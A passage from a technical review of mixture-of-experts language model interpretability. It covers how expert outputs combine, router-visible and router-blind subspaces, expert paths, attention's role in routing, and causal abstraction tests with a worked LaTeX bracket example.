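The tokens an expert processes, or even a label for it, don't reveal what it does for the rest of the model. Later layers receive only the sum of what the active experts add to the residual stream, so the effect of one expert's output may depend on the outputs of the others. Attention supplies most of the context in the expert's input.

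### What happens when experts' outputs add up

In the invented layer from the first section, expert 1 adds (1.28, 0) to the residual stream and expert 2 adds (−0.24, 0.96). Whether these contributions reinforce or offset each other depends on the direction along which a later component reads the stream.

| Direction read | From expert 1 | From expert 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1.28 | 0.24 | 1.52 |
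| (1, 0) | 1.28 | −0.24 | 1.04 |
| (1.2, −1.3) | 1.54 | −1.54 | 0 |

The experts reinforce each other along (1, 0.5), partly cancel along (1, 0), and cancel completely along (1.2, −1.3), so a later component that reads only along that last direction behaves as if neither had run. An analyst can still attribute a logit to separate experts by recording each output before the addition. Later layers receive only the sum, (1.04, 0.96), which countless other pairs of outputs could have produced.

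An early expert also affects which later experts run. With both outputs added, the token leaves the layer as (2.04, 2.96). Suppose the next layer runs one expert and chooses between A, with router vector (1, 0), and B, with router vector (0, 1). If we ignore attention, A scores 2.04 and B scores 2.96, so B runs. Without expert 2, the token would be (2.28, 2) and A would run. Removing expert 2 therefore removes its output and also replaces B with A, and any change in the model's answer could come from either.

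Interference is usually weaker than it looks in two dimensions. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. *FastMMoE* (2025) reports the same for expert outputs in most layers of a model that handles images and text. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for right angles, was close to zero, and it rose to between 0.05 and 0.14 when the researchers kept only 32 main directions. But outputs at right angles can still use the same coordinates. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but adding either one to a vector changes both of its coordinates.

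Different sets of experts can also produce nearly the same total output. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) examined tokens whose experts changed when several models were merged into one. The dropped experts and their replacements had very different outputs, with average cosine similarities below 0.1 even for the best-matched pair. Yet the layer's total output under the old and new routes had an average cosine of 0.90 to 0.98. Random routes with the same overlap scored only 0.11 to 0.15 lower, so much of this agreement comes from the experts that both routes share. The remaining agreement suggests that some sets of experts are partly interchangeable even when the individual experts in them are not.

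In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a layer's contribution to a fact comes from one expert. They used prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured how far the logit of the true answer, Virginia, exceeded that of a false one, Milan. Adding noise to the subject of the prompt shrinks this difference. They added this noise, then restored parts of the noise-free computation at the last token.

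In layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the output of all the experts raised the difference by 0.90 on average. Restoring the output of one particular expert raised it by 0.46, well above the average for the layer's other active experts. In layer 19 of Mixtral, the most promising single expert did worse than the other active one. Restoring both necessarily recovered the layer's effect, because only two experts run. These are only two models, and they differ in many ways, but they show that tracing a fact to an MoE layer doesn't guarantee that a single expert is responsible.

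### Giving each expert its own coordinates

Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, tested the objection about shared outputs directly by building a model without them. In their design, MoWE, every selected expert still reads the whole residual stream, but it writes only to its own fixed slice of the output coordinates. If Sₑ is the slice that belongs to expert e, the layer's output there is

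y[Sₑ] = gₑ uₑ(x)

when the expert runs and zero when it doesn't, where uₑ(x) is the expert's short output and gₑ is its router weight. If expert 1 in the invented layer owned the first coordinate and expert 2 the second, they would add (1.28, 0) and (0, 0.96), and their sum would show both contributions separately.

The first test was an artificial task with known hidden causes. Each example has one of 32 causes, which makes 18 of 256 observation bits and 8 of 128 target bits likely to be on. The model must predict the target from the observation alone. Mankash and colleagues trained dense, standard MoE and MoWE networks with 128-dimensional residual streams. The last two had 32 experts per layer, four of them active. In the MoWE network, the 128 coordinates were divided among the 32 experts, so each had its own four.

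All three networks predicted 97.8% of the target bits correctly, the best the noise allows. The two routers tracked the cause about equally well. The choice of experts carried 2.97 nats of information about the cause in the standard MoE and 3.01 in MoWE, out of a possible ln 32 ≈ 3.47.

The difference was in the residual stream. For each coordinate, the researchers measured its correlation with every cause, converted the 32 absolute values into shares p that sum to one, and calculated an effective number of causes:

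N = exp(−Σ p ln p)

N is 1 for a coordinate associated with one cause and 4 for a coordinate associated equally with four. MoWE's coordinates mixed fewer causes than those of the other networks. Setting one of its four-coordinate slices to zero also harmed predictions for a narrower set of causes than doing the same in the standard MoE. Routing by cause was therefore not enough to separate the causes in the residual stream.

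The experts in the standard MoE already interfered little with each other. Their interference score averaged 0.0096, about a tenth of the maximum. With four of 32 experts active, the score can't exceed 3/32, or about 0.094, because it averages over all pairs of experts and most pairs aren't active together. The experts mostly used separate directions, but those directions didn't line up with single coordinates.

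The slice test also suits MoWE better, because four neighbouring coordinates form a unit there and an arbitrary group elsewhere. A fairer test would remove one expert's output from the standard MoE before the addition. The standard MoE's router tracks the causes just as well, so the damage might be equally selective. The experiment shows that the standard model's stream is harder to read, but it doesn't show whether its experts are also harder to read.

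Mankash and colleagues then trained language models with 19 layers on 10 billion tokens of scientific text and code. The two sparse designs had 768 tiny experts per layer, 38 of them active, and each MoWE expert owned a single coordinate. To measure readability, a language model described a coordinate from 20 passages in which it was strongly active, then scored how well the description fitted 20 others. If r is that score and q is the score for a description borrowed from another coordinate, readability is

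(r − q) / (1 − q)

The researchers also measured it after a random rotation, which replaces the model's own coordinates with arbitrary directions in the same space.

| | Dense | MoWE | Standard MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 103.5 | 274.2 | 363.7 |
| Loss | 2.452 | 2.417 | 2.22 |
| Fit of own description, r | 0.573 | 0.601 | 0.630 |
| Fit of borrowed description, q | 0.317 | 0.162 | 0.495 |
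| Readability | 0.375 | 0.523 | 0.268 |
| Readability after rotation | 0.375 | 0.384 | 0.289 |
| Readability of SAE features | 0.489 | 0.556 | – |

MoWE's coordinates were the most readable, roughly matching the features of an SAE trained on the dense model. The standard MoE's coordinates were less readable than the dense model's and no more readable than arbitrary directions. In a smaller pair of models, the standard MoE again scored lower than the dense model (0.193 versus 0.388) in the one layer tested. These results count against the idea that sparse routing alone makes a model more readable. They don't contradict the probing studies, which looked at neurons inside the experts, before their outputs were combined.

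Surprisingly, descriptions fitted their own coordinates best in the standard MoE. Its readability was low because descriptions written for other coordinates also fitted well, possibly because a few tokens cause large updates and so rank highly for many coordinates. Such overlap is less likely in MoWE, where an average coordinate receives a value on only 5% of tokens (38/768). MoWE's improvement may therefore come from how rarely each coordinate is active rather than from keeping experts apart. Training a dense model that keeps only its 38 largest output coordinates would help distinguish the two explanations.

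Separate outputs removed most of the benefit of sparse routing. The standard MoE's loss was 0.232 below the dense model's, while MoWE's was only 0.035 below, or about 15% of that improvement. The comparison isn't exact, because the standard MoE used 3.3% more computation per token than MoWE and had a third more parameters. All the models are also tiny by current standards, and the readability scores come from one trained model of each kind.

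The separation also doesn't last beyond a single layer. Expert 402 in layer 3 and expert 402 in layer 7 write to the same coordinate of the residual stream, and attention heads write to every coordinate. Later layers also read every coordinate and can combine them in any way. The readability scores apply only to each layer's update before it is added to the residual stream.

In one case study, Mankash and colleagues traced the prediction "degrees" after "A right angle is 90" through four coordinates in layers 3, 7, 8 and 13, all with labels related to numbers or measurement. Setting all four to zero lowered the logit for "degrees" by 1.79, far more than nearly all random groups did, but lowered its probability only from 0.715 to 0.670. The probability would have fallen to about 0.30 if the other logits had stayed the same, so the logits of rival answers must have fallen almost as much. The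 path therefore wasn't specific to "degrees", even though its labels were readable.

### What the router can and cannot read

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, leave the architecture alone and divide up the hidden state h instead. The router responds only to the directions that the rows of its matrix R span. If the columns of V are unit vectors at right angles that span the same directions, then

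h = h_vis + h_blind, where h_vis = VVᵀh and R h_blind = 0

Suppose a layer has two experts with router vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a token has h = (2.04, 2.96). The router-visible part is (2.04, 0) and the router-blind part is (0, 2.96). Changing the second number can't affect which expert runs, but the expert still receives it as input.

In real models, the router's choice depends on a very small part of the expert's input, at most 32 of 2,880 dimensions in gpt-oss-20b. Knowing why the router chose an expert therefore explains only that part, and the other 2,848 dimensions may matter just as much to what the expert does.

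The mathematics guarantees that the blind part can't affect routing in the same layer. Ye and colleagues trained probes on six MoE models to find out what each part contains, and their results are correlational.

| Probe reads | Top expert in this layer | Top expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | about 99% | about 35% |
| Blind part | about 67% | about 65–75% |

In the probing experiments, language, token identity and position were also mostly in the blind part, especially in the middle layers. The researchers call the visible part *control* and the blind part *content*. They conclude that routing depends on an abstract function of the token rather than on these surface features. They also conclude that experts turn the content of one layer into the control signal for the next.

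The difference in size complicates this reading. In gpt-oss-20b the blind part has 89 times as many dimensions as the visible part, so it would probably contain more information about almost anything. Also, 35% is far above chance for models with 32 to 128 experts per layer, so the visible part does carry information about the next choice.

They also find that the visible part changes much more between adjacent layers than the blind part does, which they describe as a control signal that rotates. But each layer's router defines its own visible part, so the visible part can change even if the hidden state doesn't. If two routers read random 32-dimensional subspaces of a 2,880-dimensional space, the visible parts of an unchanged hidden state would have a cosine similarity of only about 32/2,880, or 0.01. The finding suggests that successive routers read different directions, but it doesn't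 show that experts rewrote the signal in between.

This also suggests a simpler explanation of how the blind part predicts the next expert. If the next router reads different directions from the current one, most of what it needs is already in the current blind part. That information could pass through the layer unchanged, or attention could add it, without any expert converting content into control. Altering an expert's output and measuring how the next routing decision changes would test whether experts do this conversion.

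### Are expert paths better units than experts?

Ye and colleagues argue that the natural unit of interpretation is the expert path, the sequence of experts a token visits, because these paths are monosemantic even though single experts are polysemantic. They followed 500 occurrences of the same colon token through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paths were visibly different for colons in Python type annotations, before lists and in clock times.

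They also recorded the top-scoring expert in each of layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens with identical paths often had related meanings across languages. One group included "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish *grasa* (fat), and another included "Adidas", "McDonald" and the Chinese name for Lenovo.

These groups are striking, but it may not take much to produce them. Nine layers of 32 experts allow

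32⁹ ≈ 3.5 × 10¹³

paths, or about 3.5 million for every token in the sample. If experts were chosen independently and evenly, hardly any two tokens would share a path, so tokens that do share one must have very similar hidden states in nine successive layers. A group selected so strictly will tend to be coherent whether or not the model uses the path for anything.

In practice, choices in successive layers depend on each other, so tokens use far fewer paths. If the first layer offered 32 choices and each later layer only four likely continuations, there would be 32 × 4⁸, or about 2.1 million, paths, which still leaves only about five tokens per path. Recording only the top expert also leaves out the other three that run in each layer of gpt-oss-20b. Including them would give 35,960 possible sets of four experts in every layer.

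The researchers' control shows how common coherent groups are. They sorted tokens into 32 clusters per layer using the visible part, the blind part or the full hidden state, then grouped tokens that shared a cluster in all nine layers. An automatic scorer judged at least 95% of the groups interpretable in all three cases, including the blind part, which has no influence on the router in its own layer.

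The groups differed in how varied their tokens were. Ten tokens sampled from a group included 4.3 distinct ones on average when the groups were based on the visible part, compared with 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the full hidden state. Groups based on the blind part were therefore mostly repeats of a single token. The mix of different words in the visible-part groups is the best evidence that routing captures something more abstract than the word itself.

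The result would be more convincing with a comparison to other 32-dimensional subspaces, since any small part of the hidden state might lose some information about token identity. A random subspace might not reproduce the result, because random projections roughly preserve which vectors are close together. The 32 directions in which hidden states vary most would be a harder test. Without such comparisons, it is unclear how much of the variety is due to routing and how much to using fewer dimensions.

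None of this shows that paths affect what a model does. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested whether they do by forcing tokens onto chosen paths in Qwen3-30B-A3B. A concept's path consisted of the expert in each layer that most often had the highest router score for the concept's tokens. To force tokens onto a path, they added a constant to its experts' scores during generation. In one experiment they forced colons in Python type annotations onto the path for clock times. The share of digits in the text that followed rose from 0.087 to 0.792, compared with 0.018 for a path of random experts.

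Paths for topics had much weaker effects. A path built from Chinese religious words raised the probability of English religious words to only 0.83%, compared with 0.12% for a random path, and the generated text hardly changed. The paths for religion and money had clear effects, the path for law had a weak one, and the paths for six other topics had no reliable effect. The path for digits may have a stronger effect because each digit makes another more likely. Forcing that path for only the first four generated tokens raised the share of digits to 0.60.

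These interventions show that the choice of experts can change the output, which the clustering results could not show. But forcing an expert also makes it unusually dominant, raising its weight from the 0.42 typical of a top expert to about 0.96. When Athmaram and colleagues set the religion experts' weight to 0.42 before rescaling, religious words still became 3.45 times as likely as normal. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. The religion path's effect also varied between models, from sizeable in Qwen1.5-MoE to little in OLMoE and none in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

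The experiments don't show that the path as a whole is the unit, either. Forcing a path promotes one expert in each of many layers, so the result could be the sum of separate effects. A natural path might also be a by-product of the hidden state, with no special role in the computation. Removing one expert that the model had chosen itself did no more damage than removing a matched expert outside the path. The researchers have not yet tried removing whole paths.

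Even if paths are more coherent than experts, there are far too many for anyone to read a description of each. A path can still be useful for looking up tokens that the model treats alike.

### How attention shapes what an expert does

An expert needs information from other positions to distinguish a colon in a clock time from one in a line of Python, and only attention can supply that information. In a standard transformer block, attention adds its output to the residual stream just before the router reads it, so both the router and the experts receive a vector that already contains context.

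Because the router is linear, it is possible to calculate how much each attention head changes an expert's score. Ignoring normalisation,

sᵢ = rᵢ · x₀ + Σₕ rᵢ · aₕ

where rᵢ is the expert's router vector, x₀ is the residual stream before attention, and aₕ is the output of head h. In the invented layer, a head that adds (0, 1.1) to the token at (1, 2) raises expert 3's score from 0 to 1.1, and expert 3 replaces expert 2. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, extend this kind of calculation recursively, to trace a routing decision back to components in earlier layers.

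The sum shows that attention contributes to routing, but not whether particular heads work with particular experts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* that they do, based on experiments with factual prompts such as "The capital of Canada is the city of". In their account, heads in Qwen1.5-MoE identify Canada as a country and guide the router to experts that supply the capital. Their headline evidence is a correlation of 0.68 between attention heads and experts, but the body of the paper gives that figure for two experts, possibly through a misprint, and 0.62 for a head and an expert in layer 23. A correlation can't show that the head caused the router to select the expert, since the head and the expert may both respond to the same country name.

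They therefore also intervened on the model. Suppressing one head in layer 19 cut the average router probability of the top four experts by 54%. It also reduced the model's mean reciprocal rank by 29%. This score is higher when the right answer ranks nearer the top. Forcing one layer-20 expert to run brought the score to 85% of its original value. If the head was still suppressed, as the paper implies, the score rose from 71% to 85% of its original value, so forcing the expert to run recovered about half of the loss.

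This is causal evidence that the head affects routing, but weak evidence of a partnership. Suppressing any influential head would disturb the residual stream and probably the routing too, so the result needs a comparison with other heads of similar importance. The paper also traces influence from a head in layer 22 to an expert in layer 21, which is impossible within a single pass through the model because layer 21 finishes before layer 22 begins.

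Kosmopoulou, Tsetsilas and colleagues (2026) show more clearly in *Attention-Aware Routing* that routing and attention affect each other. They gave OLMoE's routers in layers 9 to 15 an additional input, which lists how much the current token attends to each of the last 40 positions, averaged over heads. They trained only the routing parameters and froze everything else, including the attention heads and the experts.

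Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, rose from 51.99% with ordinary router training to 55.36%. An ordinary router receives only what attention has already written to the hidden state, so the gain suggests that the attention pattern contains useful information that the router lacked.

The information in the window seems to matter, not just the extra parameters in the modified routers. In a version applied to every layer, a window of 20 positions brought an improvement of about two percentage points and a window of 10 brought none, even though the two add almost the same number of parameters.

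The new routing changed attention in turn. Models often place a large share of their attention on the first token of a text, which is called an attention sink. When Kosmopoulou and colleagues modified the routers from layer 9 onwards, the sink grew from layer 10 onwards. They trained only the routing and left the attention weights unchanged, so the new routing caused this growth. Different experts ran in layer 9 and wrote different vectors to the residual stream, so the heads in layer 10 responded differently.

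Stronger sinks and better reasoning appeared together, but Kosmopoulou and colleagues only hypothesize that the sinks caused the improvement. The routing changes could have improved the answers in some other way and strengthened the sinks as a side effect. Applying the changes to every layer also lowered average accuracy on the MMLU exam by 2.1 percentage points, with the largest losses in subjects that depend on recall, such as biology and philosophy. Starting the changes in later layers avoided most of this loss.

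An expert's output can affect the experts in the next layer through attention. For example, the output of an expert in layer 9 can change which tokens the attention heads in layer 10 attend to, and so what context the experts in layer 10 receive. A description based only on the expert's own inputs and outputs would miss this effect, as would direct logit attribution.

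## What would make an expert a functional module?

An expert can interact with attention and with other experts and still do a distinct job. The first section distinguished computational from functional modularity. A network has computational modularity if different parameters run for different inputs, whatever those parameters do. Every MoE layer has this by design. A network has functional modularity if each part does a distinct job that a researcher can describe and intervene on separately.

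It is easy to build a network whose experts are not functional modules. One way is to make eight identical copies of a trained dense feed-forward layer and add a router that sends each token to one of them. Only an eighth of the new layer's parameters then run for each token, and the routing record shows which ones. But every copy does the original layer's whole job, so swapping any two would change nothing. Further training could make the copies differ, but the architecture doesn't ensure that they would develop distinct jobs.

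### Modules with and without jobs of their own

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, studied whether training gives modules distinct jobs. They trained about 20,000 small networks on artificial data, where they knew what the jobs were. Each example came with a label c for one of 2 to 32 rules. In the simplest version, each rule was a different weighted sum of two inputs:

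y = α(c) · x₁ + β(c) · x₂

The modular networks had one module for each rule but had to learn when to use each module. In another set of networks, the researchers assigned each rule its own module in advance.

The networks with assigned modules usually performed best, especially when there were many rules. Those that had to learn the assignment were only slightly better than a single undivided network. Their modules specialised poorly, and this got worse as the number of rules grew. In one example, one module was never active and another handled two rules. Perfect specialisation was possible in these networks, but ordinary training didn't produce it, often not even when the choice of module depended only on the rule label.

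Mittal and colleagues suggest load balancing as one possible remedy. But random routing would also balance the load, and it would get the worst possible score on one of their measures of specialisation. That measure is 1 − I(m; r)/log R, where R is the number of rules and I(m; r) is the mutual information between the module and the rule. It is 0 if each rule has its own module and 1 if the choice of module is unrelated to the rule. The small networks they studied blend the outputs of all their modules instead of running only a few, so the results are a reason for caution about MoE language models rather than direct evidence.

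Functional modules can also form in a network without architectural divisions. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, define a module as the set of weights a network needs for a particular task. To find it, they freeze a trained network and learn a mask that keeps or removes each weight, with a penalty for keeping weights. In networks trained to both add and multiply, the two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers.

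In a second experiment, networks computed two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. The networks learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights, although using the same weights for both sums would have been more efficient. When the researchers removed the weights that a feed-forward network needed for the first sum, its accuracy fell to 20% on that sum but only to 94% on the other. Experts may duplicate one another in a similar way. If two experts do the same job, changing one might have little effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it doesn't do that job.

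### Matching a network to an algorithm

Architectural boundaries are neither sufficient nor necessary for functional modules, so researchers need to test function directly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) provides a test that compares a network with an algorithm that researchers think it carries out.

The algorithm is the high-level model, H. It consists of variables, the values each can take, and rules for computing some variables from others. The network is the low-level model, L, and its variables are its activations. An alignment between H and L gives each variable in H a set of activations, with no overlap between sets, and a way to translate the values of those activations into values of the variable. The remaining activations go into a leftover set.

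H is a causal abstraction of L under this alignment if

τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i))

for every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart in the algorithm. L(i) is the state of the network under the intervention, τ translates that state into values of the high-level variables, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as making the matching change in the algorithm.

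The usual intervention is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a source input, records the value of some component, and inserts that value while the network processes a different, base input, so the component only takes values that the network produces. The researcher then makes the matching swap in the algorithm, and the algorithm's output is the prediction for the network's output. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls this prediction the counterfactual label.

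Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Suppose the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, and the source input is square, triangle, triangle, triangle. Exactly one pair matches in each input, so both answers are "false". If the algorithm takes the variable "the first pair matches" from the source and everything else from the base, neither pair matches and the answer becomes "true". A network that passes this test can't be repeating the answer to either input.

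They built a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm, and it passes every such test. Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure how often the two agree. This is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = 𝔼ᵢ 1[output of τ(L(i)) = output of H(ω(i))]

The term 1[…] is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, and 𝔼ᵢ is the average over the interventions tested. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy, measured against the algorithm's outputs.

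### A worked example with a LaTeX bracket

Suppose someone thinks one expert carries the variable "a LaTeX bracket is open". The prompts, numbers and results in this example are invented. The algorithm predicts the next token using two intermediate variables, whether a bracket is open and whether the expression so far is complete. If the expression is incomplete, the next token is another term. If it is complete, the next token closes the bracket if one is open and otherwise ends the formula.

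| Prompt | Formula so far | Bracket open? | Complete? | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `\sqrt{y` | yes | yes | `}` |
| 2 | `\sqrt{y+` | yes | no | term |
| 3 | `y` | no | yes | end |
| 4 | `y+` | no | no | term |

The alignment maps the first variable to the expert's weighted contribution to the residual stream at the last token. Each test runs the base prompt but replaces this contribution with the one from a source prompt. The prediction uses the value of "bracket open" from the source prompt and the value of "complete" from the base prompt.

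Now suppose the expert's real function is narrower. It strongly promotes `}` when a bracket is due to close, as in prompt 1. The router doesn't select it on the other three prompts, so we count its contribution there as zero. The table gives the network's output after each swap, with the prediction in brackets where the two differ.

| Base | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
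| 1 | – | end (predicted `}`) | end | end |
| 2 | `}` (predicted term) | – | term | term |
| 3 | `}` | end (predicted `}`) | – | end |
| 4 | `}` (predicted term) | term | term | – |

The outputs match in 8 of the 12 swaps, so the IIA is about 0.67. An expert with no effect would score the same, because the predicted token differs from the base prompt's own token in only four swaps. An IIA therefore means little without a baseline. Counting only those four swaps would have the opposite problem, because the bracket-closing expert matches the prediction in three of them and would appear to carry the variable.

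The most informative swap puts the expert's contribution from prompt 2 into prompt 3. Prompt 2 has an open bracket and prompt 3 has a complete expression, so the hypothesis predicts that the network will output `}`, even though that isn't the correct next token for either prompt. The network ends the formula instead. The expert therefore helps to close brackets, but it doesn't carry the information that one is open.

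### When the router hasn't selected the expert

Counting an unselected expert's contribution as zero was a choice, and other choices can change the result. A component in a dense model has a value on every input, so researchers can always swap that value, but an expert has an output only when the router selects it. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to swap the expert's contribution, the routing choice, or both.

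For the swap from prompt 1 into prompt 3, the hypothesis predicts `}`. Suppose the layer runs two experts, and on prompt 3 these are A and C. The next table shows how much each component raises the logit for `}` relative to the logit for ending the formula, ignoring effects through later layers.

| Intervention on prompt 3 | A | C | Bracket expert | Rest of network | Total | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
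| None | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.2 | −1.8 | end |
| Add the contribution from prompt 1 | −0.6 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | `}` |
| Replace C with the contribution from prompt 1 | −0.6 | 0 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 1.2 | `}` |
| Replace C and run the bracket expert on prompt 3 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 | end |

The expert passes under the first two rules but not the third. The second rule also overstates the expert's effect, because 1.0 of the change comes from removing C. Under the third rule, the expert processes a prompt with no open bracket, so the intervention transfers the routing decision but not the information in the expert's output.

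The right rule depends on the hypothesis. If the expert's contribution carries the variable, and its absence means that no bracket is open, the first rule fits best. If the routing choice itself carries the variable, the third fits best. Under the first rule, however, three experts contribute to a layer that normally runs two. Adding one expert also normally removes another, and the experts' weights may have to sum to one. These constraints make it harder to treat the experts in a layer as independent variables in an algorithm, because some combinations of their values can never occur naturally.

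Published studies differ on this, and results obtained under different rules are not directly comparable. Lu and colleagues, whose work on factual recall came up in the previous section, used the first rule. They kept the routing fixed, counted an unselected expert's contribution as zero, and didn't rescale the other weights. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) uses a rule closer to the third. It replaces active experts with inactive ones on the same prompt, recomputes the weights by the model's usual method, and lets the routers in other layers respond unless an experiment fixes them too.

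### What ablation, attribution and labels leave out

The bracket-closing expert would probably pass the more common tests. Removing it on prompt 1 makes the network end the formula instead of writing `}`, as expected if the expert carried the variable. Direct logit attribution shows it strongly favours `}`. A language model given the expert's top examples might well label it "tracks open LaTeX brackets", and that label could score highly on similar examples.

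Ablation isn't enough because it has no source prompt. In the example, all three swaps into prompt 1 set the expert's contribution to zero, as an ablation would, so they must all produce the same output. But the hypothesis predicts `}` when the source is prompt 2 and the end of the formula when it is prompt 3 or 4, so at least one prediction is wrong. An ablation can't reveal this conflict because it doesn't test a separate prediction for each source. Geiger and colleagues formalize the limitation by treating an ablation study as an algorithm with an input, an output and a switch for whether the component is intact. The algorithm has no variable for the concept itself, so the study can show whether the model uses the concept but not how.

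Changing an expert's routing score has a similar limitation. *What Gets Activated* (2026) estimates an expert's causal effect by shifting router scores by one unit before the softmax and measuring how much the model's predictions change. This shows how sensitive the output is to the expert, but not what information the expert provides.

Attribution doesn't involve an intervention. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate label doesn't prove an expert has a causal effect, so they added a trigger-target test. They took ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers and used each expert's label to generate 20 prompts. Each prompt had a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. They then ranked all the experts in the layer by their direct attribution to the target.

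In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router almost never selected it. Herbst and colleagues conclude that this captures the model's true causal mechanics and confirms the expert as a valid unit of analysis. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token and the other 56 have an attribution of zero, so any selected expert that promotes the target even slightly ranks in the top eight. The test shows that labels can predict when an expert will run and which words it will promote. However, the researchers never changed the expert's contribution, so they couldn't tell an expert that tracks open brackets from one that closes them.

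### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

A flexible enough alignment can make almost any network pass an interchange test. The variables of an algorithm often don't correspond to separate neurons, so researchers usually transform the activations first and look for the variables in the new coordinates. The most common method learns a rotation that maximizes IIA, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows far more complicated transformations.

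Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the transformation is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof also makes some assumptions that they consider reasonable in practice. The main one is that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so each layer still contains the whole input in some form, and a sufficiently complicated transformation can compute any of the algorithm's variables from it. Another is that for every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it, so the transformation can also make a swap produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

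The concern also arises in experiments. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear transformation, language models with random weights reached an IIA of 100%, although they couldn't do the task. With rotations, IIA followed the model's performance more closely as training went on, but it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy.

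One safeguard is to test the alignment on new data. When the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training, the learned transformation gave a low IIA. Another is to restrict the transformation in advance, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much. They recommend choosing the restriction case by case, based on how the model is likely to represent the information.

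Fixed expert boundaries provide a restriction that doesn't depend on the researcher's judgement. A rotation of OLMoE's 2,048-dimensional residual stream has about 2.1 million adjustable numbers. Choosing one of the model's 1,024 experts takes ten yes-or-no decisions, and the translation from the expert's contribution to the variable follows from what the algorithm computes on the same inputs. This leaves very little room for overfitting, so a high IIA for an expert chosen in advance would be much stronger evidence than the same score from a learned transformation. Trying all 1,024 experts and keeping the best would weaken that evidence, but testing the chosen expert on a second set of prompts could correct for this.

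This restriction can make an expert fail the test even when the model uses the algorithm, because the model might represent the variable in two experts together or in one direction within an expert's output. In the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, alignments that used the original neurons without any transformation generally had the lowest IIA, even in networks that solved the task almost perfectly. Swapping an expert's whole contribution also transfers everything else it writes to the residual stream. If most experts have several unrelated functions, as earlier sections suggest, this could disturb the output for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

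Expert boundaries also don't limit how many algorithms a researcher can try, and several may fit equally well. Geiger and colleagues argue that causal abstraction shouldn't assume any particular units, and that researchers should test whether a proposed division is useful. On that view, experts are natural candidates, but they have no special status until tests show that dividing the model into experts is useful.

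### How close published tests come

No published study appears to measure the IIA of a single expert. In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) do something similar for whole layers. They asked nine MoE models to judge whether a step in a solution was correct, using 290 pairs of solutions in which one had a correct step and the other had its first error at that step. They recorded activations on one solution and inserted them while the model judged another. Depending on the experiment, they swapped the router's scores, the combined output of the experts, or the residual stream after the layer. They then measured how strongly the model preferred "incorrect" to "correct".

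Swapping activations within a pair can seem to transfer information about correctness when it only confuses the model. Suppose the preference is −1 for the correct solution and +1 for the faulty one, and confusion from the swap moves both to 0. Each has then moved one point towards the other's original value. Du and colleagues therefore also took activations from a correct and a faulty solution to another problem, inserted each into the same base solution, and compared the results. Simple confusion affects both runs equally, so it cancels out.

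Linear probes detected information about correctness in the router's scores in all eight models with recorded activations, scoring 0.80 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. Swapping the scores in every layer also moved the verdict in all nine models, by more than random changes of the same size. But whether the source step was correct made a clear difference in only one model, gpt-oss-20b. A researcher who had used only probes, or only measured the size of the effect, could easily have concluded that the router passes on its information about correctness.

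The same comparison gave a positive result for the combined expert outputs in five models and for the residual stream in eight, even though these swaps affected only a single layer and the last token. So when MoE layers pass on information about correctness, it seems to be mostly in the experts' outputs rather than in which experts run. Correct and faulty steps also differ in wording, which seems to explain much of the residual-stream effect in OLMoE. The swaps replaced the experts' combined output, so it's unclear from them whether any single expert carries the information.

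Lu and colleagues intervened on single experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert's output restored 0.46 of the right answer's lead on noised prompts, but it had almost no effect (−0.03) when it was taken from a prompt about a different fact. The expert's output therefore depends on the particular fact. But the right answer never became the model's top prediction, and Lu and colleagues didn't specify a variable that the expert was supposed to carry.

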